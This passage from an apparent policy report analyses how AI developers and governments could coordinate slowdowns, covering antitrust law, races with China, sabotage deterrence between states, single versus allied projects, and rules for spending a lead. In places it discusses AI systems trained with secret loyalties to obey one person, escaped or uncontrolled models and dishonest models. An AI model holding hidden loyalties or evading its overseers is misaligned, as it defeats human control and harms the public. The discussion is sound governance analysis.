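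The accord could also make a later limit easier to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes it harder for firms to slow down together, and auditors who examine models during training can see how capable a developer's unreleased systems are. The companies could use their regular meetings to agree on the thresholds that OpenAI proposes. But if Congress passed a law containing only the four commitments, each developer would still decide its own speed.

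### Why a pause can look like a cartel

Competition law makes it risky for developers to agree on a slowdown by themselves. Felstead explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the reasons for them. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, because companies that produce less can charge more. A joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat it the same way.

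Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from them. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government did not.

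The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, and high if the companies sign a contract with one another. Each company could instead sign a contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and call the pauses. This would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that make a pause effective would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had an agreement.

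Developers have more freedom to cooperate on safety standards. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting work. He suggests the law should distinguish agreements on research speed and safety from agreements on prices or output. A limit on research would free compute to serve customers, so developers might sell more of their existing services while delaying better ones. But Gan's model has no prices, so it cannot show that customers would gain overall.

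European law presents a similar problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition, and it specifically includes agreements to limit technical development. An agreement can qualify for an exemption if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Developers could argue that a safer model is a better product and that they would still compete on price and quality. They would have more trouble showing that a deliberate slowdown promotes technical progress.

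Felstead would prefer Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Until then, he suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explain when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, which could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

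Amodei also says that some kinds of coordination will need government support. Altman argues that developers can start without a new law or an antitrust exemption, citing independent auditors as an example. Both can be right, since a company can hire an auditor or write a safety case without any agreement with its rivals. The law is a much greater obstacle to a joint limit on speed, which Gan finds missing from the accord.

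### When an outsider keeps going

Developers that slow down together can still be overtaken by one outside the group. A U.S. law could bind every developer in the United States, but not those in China. Freedom Bunker reports that, according to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Gan's common rule would delay the end of his scenario by 51 months, more than four times the longest lead in that range.

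He therefore also works out the best common rule that delays the finish by no more than 12 months. The table compares this rule with other research shares in his model.

| Delay | Research share | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| About 4 months | 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| 51 months | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

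With a year to spare, the group gets about two fifths of the benefit of a rule with no deadline. These figures assume that developers slow down throughout and give the freed compute to customers. The group could do better by using the year for the early 12-month pause described earlier, with research compute moved to safety, which brings the chance of catastrophe down to 15 percent. The group would also have more time if the outsider depended on copying its work.

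To keep China from overtaking during a slowdown, Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). These measures may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

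The two governments have taken one small step. In a note to his November essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help each side respond to an escaped model or avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit either country's development or let either side check what the other is doing.

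Checking a limit between countries would be harder than checking one between American companies. Evaluators with an employee's access could learn a rival country's technical secrets, so each government would have reason to keep the other's inspectors out. Large data centres are easier to observe, and Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. But Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, in quantities that outsiders can estimate only very roughly, so counting only the chips inside each country could miss a very large breach.

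## How to govern a coalition that is far ahead

Developers that slow down together can do so only until an outsider catches up, so lengthening their lead is one way to get more time for safety. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to do this. Critics reply that trying to get far ahead could start a war or give a few people too much power, and that the leader might not use the extra time for safety.

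### The case for a longer lead

Anthropic made its case in May 2026 with two scenarios for 2028. In one, tighter controls on chips and distillation have given the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, the US government has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

Anthropic thinks a close race would make American and Chinese companies more likely to release models before testing them properly, and make governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large American lead would relieve this pressure and, in Anthropic's view, make talks with China on AI safety more productive, because the United States would have more influence.

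The company also cares who leads. It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this limit. It adds that only three of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. None had published tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

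A lead can also give defenders a head start. Claude Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into attacks, and Anthropic let selected partners use it before other developers had a similar model. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used those flaws before anyone fixed them.

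In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). It could do extra alignment work while AI was rapidly improving itself, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that Anthropic published its paper during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls.

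A more serious weakness is that Anthropic proposes no rule requiring anyone to use the lead for safety work. In its favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028. A leader with enough compute could keep pulling ahead whether it did a great deal of extra safety work or none. Several American developers would also share the frontier, and without a common rule they could race one another as closely as they do now.

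### The case against racing for one

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) accept that an American lead is worth having but object to treating AI as a race that the country must win at any cost. They argue that competition over AI has no finish line, so getting ahead brings only a temporary advantage. Anthropic also warns that the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line.

They expect leads to be short because knowledge leaks. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the released model that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Better security could not have prevented this leak.

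Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. These leads depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing experience. If Arbel and Tokson are right that leads of this kind last longer, an advantage in chips should outlast one in methods, which would support Anthropic's emphasis on export controls.

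Their greatest concern is that talk of a race makes AI less safe. Such talk gives companies an excuse to neglect safety and leads officials to skip the cost-benefit analysis they would do for other technologies. Each country's investment then convinces the other that the race is real. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that moving too slowly on military AI is riskier than imperfect alignment. The United States was already ahead when he said this, so a lead does not by itself make a government careful.

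China may not be racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds no clear sign in China's public conduct that it is trying to get there first, and notes that neither China nor the United States has adopted the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. An American rush to superintelligence could therefore provoke China into racing in earnest.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and argues that this advantage is a reason not to race. Other countries would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A builder that lost control of the system would face something able to defeat a superpower's armed forces. If the builder kept control, the people in charge would have enormous power over their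 fellow citizens.

From this they conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. The two developers in the example at the start of the report are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would lose 50 in a catastrophe, and in a trust dilemma if each would lose 1,000.

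Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on a sudden leap in military power. If AI improves gradually, they expect other countries to keep up through their own projects. They also distinguish a race to superintelligence from a general effort to stay ahead in technology, so their argument is stronger against a crash programme than against export controls.

They think an agreement not to build superintelligence would be easy to verify, because such a project would look very different from civilian AI. This is doubtful in 2026, when private companies train the most capable models on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers.

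### When rivals rush, steal or attack

A rival that is falling behind might put more money into research or take more risks. If the leader slowed down by 25 percent and the rival kept its pace, a 12-month lead would last 48 months. If the rival also sped up by 25 percent, the lead would last 24 months. A rival that speeds up therefore reduces the leader's slack but doesn't eliminate it, unless the leader was only just ahead.

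Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that China might merge its own AI projects if the United States did. That would also reduce the gain but not cancel it, because by the earlier estimates the five leading American developers would together have about twice China's compute, enough to move roughly half of their research compute to safety.

How a merger would affect theft is harder to predict. Forethought, a research organisation, expects one project to have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but also to attract earlier and more determined attacks. A very large project would have many staff and buildings, any of which could give a spy a way in. If a rival stole the finished model, most of the lead would disappear at once.

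A rival could also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear attacks. Any country that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its project. They might secretly interfere with training, launch cyberattacks or even bomb data centres. There is a precedent for this thinking, since the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

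Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this threat already exists and could keep the peace. If it worked, it would restrain a leader much as a common rule does. They recommend that countries state in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, make their data centres more transparent to one another and build them far from cities.

The threat may not work so well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme, and whether China or the United States would bomb a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack would become more likely if they could see that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, adds to the danger because China and the United States could already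 come into conflict over it.

According to Katzke and Futerman, a rival that thinks it can still win has less reason to attack. So a long lead, which relieves the pressure to skip safety work, can also make sabotage more likely. If the leader slows down and lets its rival get closer, the rival should be less afraid, but only if it can see that the leader is slowing down.

Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the leader will use superintelligence to dominate it, which would be a loss of 100. Sabotage has a 50 percent chance of stopping the project, but the rival would lose 30 to retaliation. Sabotage reduces the rival's expected loss from domination by 40, which is more than the 30 it would lose to retaliation, so it attacks.

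The coalition can change the rival's decision in several ways. If it convinced the rival that the chance of domination was only 50 percent, an attack would save 25 and would no longer be worthwhile. If it shared benefits worth 15, which the rival would lose by attacking, the rival would attack only if it thought the chance of domination was above 90 percent. If better protection cut the chance of successful sabotage to 25 percent, an attack would never save as much as 30. These measures matter more than a few extra months of lead, because a war would cancel everything the coalition had gained from its slack.

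### Abuse of power and undetected mistakes

Forethought argues that a single project would make it easier for a small group to seize power. No competitor could match its AI, so the project could keep its best systems to itself instead of selling them. Someone might also train secret loyalties into those systems, so that they appeared to serve everyone but would obey one person when it mattered. Fewer people outside the project would have the expertise to notice. The project would probably also work closely with the government, which would leave fewer independent institutions to resist a coup.

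The danger extends beyond one country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could in practice become a world government if AI advanced fast enough.

Abuse of power could do more harm than the extra time for safety work prevents, even though it doesn't reduce that time. Whether it does more harm depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with. Forethought puts the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 percent, so a single project that removed this risk completely would lower the total risk by less than 10 percentage points. A similar rise in the risk of permanent dictatorship would cancel that gain. In Gan's main scenario, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Someone who accepted that figure might tolerate much more concentration of power.

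Even with several developers, one could get so far ahead that the people who run it have the same advantage as those who run a coalition that is far ahead. Forethought suggests limiting this by requiring the leading developer to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The developer could also be required to sell its competitors complete models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as chips.

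At the rate of progress implied by the Institute for Progress calculation, such a model would be about 11 months behind the leader's best. Such a limit reduces the leader's slack as well as its power. If the leader paused for much longer than 11 months, its competitors could overtake it unless a common rule bound them too.

A single project also has no rival with a reason to look for faults in its models. But with only one project, a catastrophe could start in fewer places. If five independent projects each had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 23 percent. A single project would be safer than the five together even if its chance were three times as high, at 15 percent.

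Outside testers could make up for much of the lost scrutiny. Suppose that 20 percent of a project's models have a dangerous flaw that its own staff miss. If an outside team finds half of these flaws, 10 percent of the models still have an undetected one. An equally good, independent second team brings this down to 5 percent, but a team that uses the same tests as the first may find almost nothing new. Companies seldom let rivals examine unreleased models, so ordinary competition doesn't provide this checking before release.

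### Four ways to organise a coalition

A coalition could be a single national project, several companies under one regulator, a joint project of allied countries, or an agreement between the United States and China to stop. These arrangements differ in how much time they could provide for safety and in who could restrain the leader.

| Form | Source of time for safety | Main check on the leader | Main weakness |
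|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Pooled compute and a lead over other countries | The country's own laws and institutions | One government may control the project and its overseers |
| Several companies under one regulator | A common limit and a lead over outsiders | The regulator, the courts and rival companies | A weak regulator would let them race |
| Allied joint project | Compute and money from several countries | Partner countries' votes and control of equipment | Slow decisions, and more places for spies to get in |
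| US–China halt | An agreement enforced worldwide | Each country inspects the other | Neither government is willing to agree |

A national project would end most of the racing between American developers, although teams inside it might still compete. Its effect on racing with China is less clear. Pooling compute should lengthen the American lead, but bureaucracy could slow the project, and there would be less competition to encourage new ideas. A government that created the project to beat China might find a pause harder to justify politically, even with a longer lead.

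Forethought tentatively judges that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It also says nobody should be confident that centralisation would be good. It would change its mind if protecting models from theft required a single project, or if governments proved unable to regulate several companies.

If several companies operated under one regulator, each could still expose the others' mistakes and offer customers an alternative. The regulator could require them to get approval before training a much more capable model. However, the companies would have less room to spend on safety than if they pooled their research.

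As a compromise, a central project could train and test the basic models while private companies adapted them and sold access. Forethought suggests this as a way to limit the central project's power. Only one organisation would then be developing the most advanced models, but it would not control how everyone else used AI.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers a detailed plan for an allied project, modelled on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work.

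The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the models or whether to release them, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. With nine founders, any four could block such a decision. According to the plan, a group of democracies is less likely than a single country to become authoritarian, because each member would insist on protection against the others.

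The project would train models with perhaps three to ten times as much compute as companies would otherwise use. This would bring AGI sooner, which the author accepts in exchange for a lead long enough to slow down at dangerous moments. The trade makes the world safer only if the project does slow down then, because otherwise the danger comes sooner with no benefit.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, want nobody to build superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt led by the United States and China. They estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone, and that the two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years if both paused but did nothing about the rest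 of the world. With worldwide enforcement, they think the halt could last for decades.

The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

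The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. The amount of computing needed to reach a given capability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to one or two after two years to give the same protection, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

An executive council, initially made up of just the two countries, would run the agreement. Members could respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions or, in serious cases, by disrupting the offending project. So the halt would rely partly on the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but the members would have agreed in advance when to use it.

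Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build the first superintelligence and one to ten people could end up controlling it. This is a good argument against letting the race continue, but a weaker one against regulating companies strictly and letting them carry on more slowly.

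They also concede that there is no political will for such an agreement yet, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, is a less drastic version of the same idea. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that his group wants the growth AI could bring but thinks the world has to avoid the risks to benefit from that growth.

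### Rules for spending a lead

A coalition far ahead could easily put off the moment when it spends its lead. It can always find a reason to go a little further first, and no competitor will make it regret the decision. A binding rule would therefore have to settle several things before the lead exists:

- who measures the lead;
- what event makes the coalition start to slow down;
- how much of the lead it keeps in reserve;
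- who can change the rule.

Outsiders would have to estimate how long the rival would need to catch up, because a leader that wants to keep going has a reason to say that its rival is close behind. The signal to slow down could be a test result, such as one showing that a model can take over most AI research. From then on, the coalition would need permission to continue, rather than being free to continue until a regulator had grounds to stop it.

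With an 18-month lead and six months kept in reserve, the coalition could delay by up to 12 months, either by pausing or by slowing down over a longer period. If its advantage was in compute, the rule could instead set a minimum share of research compute for safety and adjust that share as that advantage grew or shrank.

Who can change the rule matters most. Forethought warns that a single project could drop its checks and balances more easily than a company can escape competition, because those checks are only a matter of policy. Under the plan for an allied project, the United States could change the rule alone unless the rule counted as a major decision.

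Partner countries could also hold some physical control. Under the same plan, half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt its models and give each founder part of the key, so that using the models would require two thirds of the founders and one government could not simply take them for itself.

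A national legislature could bar the project from lobbying, buying political advertisements or investing in the media. Auditors would need access to models during training, partly to check them for secret loyalties. The auditors should come from more than one institution and use different methods, and at least some should answer to someone other than the government that runs the project.

Strong security protects the lead, but it can also hide abuse from auditors and make rivals more suspicious. The coalition could reduce both problems by giving different groups different access. Foreign inspectors could count chips and check how the coalition was using its data centres without seeing how its models worked, and auditors with security clearance could examine the models.

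Sharing the benefits is fairer to those outside the coalition and can also give it more room for safety spending. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader has more room for safety when losing matters less to its rival. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that when the winner has a smaller advantage over the loser, a less severe potential catastrophe is enough to make both countries pause.

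Forethought proposes that the project give countries that stop training frontier models a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to its AI, and the right to trade in AI products. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Access has to be restricted because a follower could otherwise distill the project's models and shorten the lead.

The coalition could share its safety research more freely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that countries might cooperate on this even if every other agreement failed. Whoever built superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it. The coalition would lose little by publishing a method for detecting dishonest models, but it would have to hold back safety research that also made models more capable.

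Promises to respect other countries' sovereignty are harder to believe, because the coalition would have the least reason to keep them once it was powerful enough to break them. Countries outside the coalition would have more reason to trust it if it gave them some control before then, such as part of the key to its models or a switch of their own.
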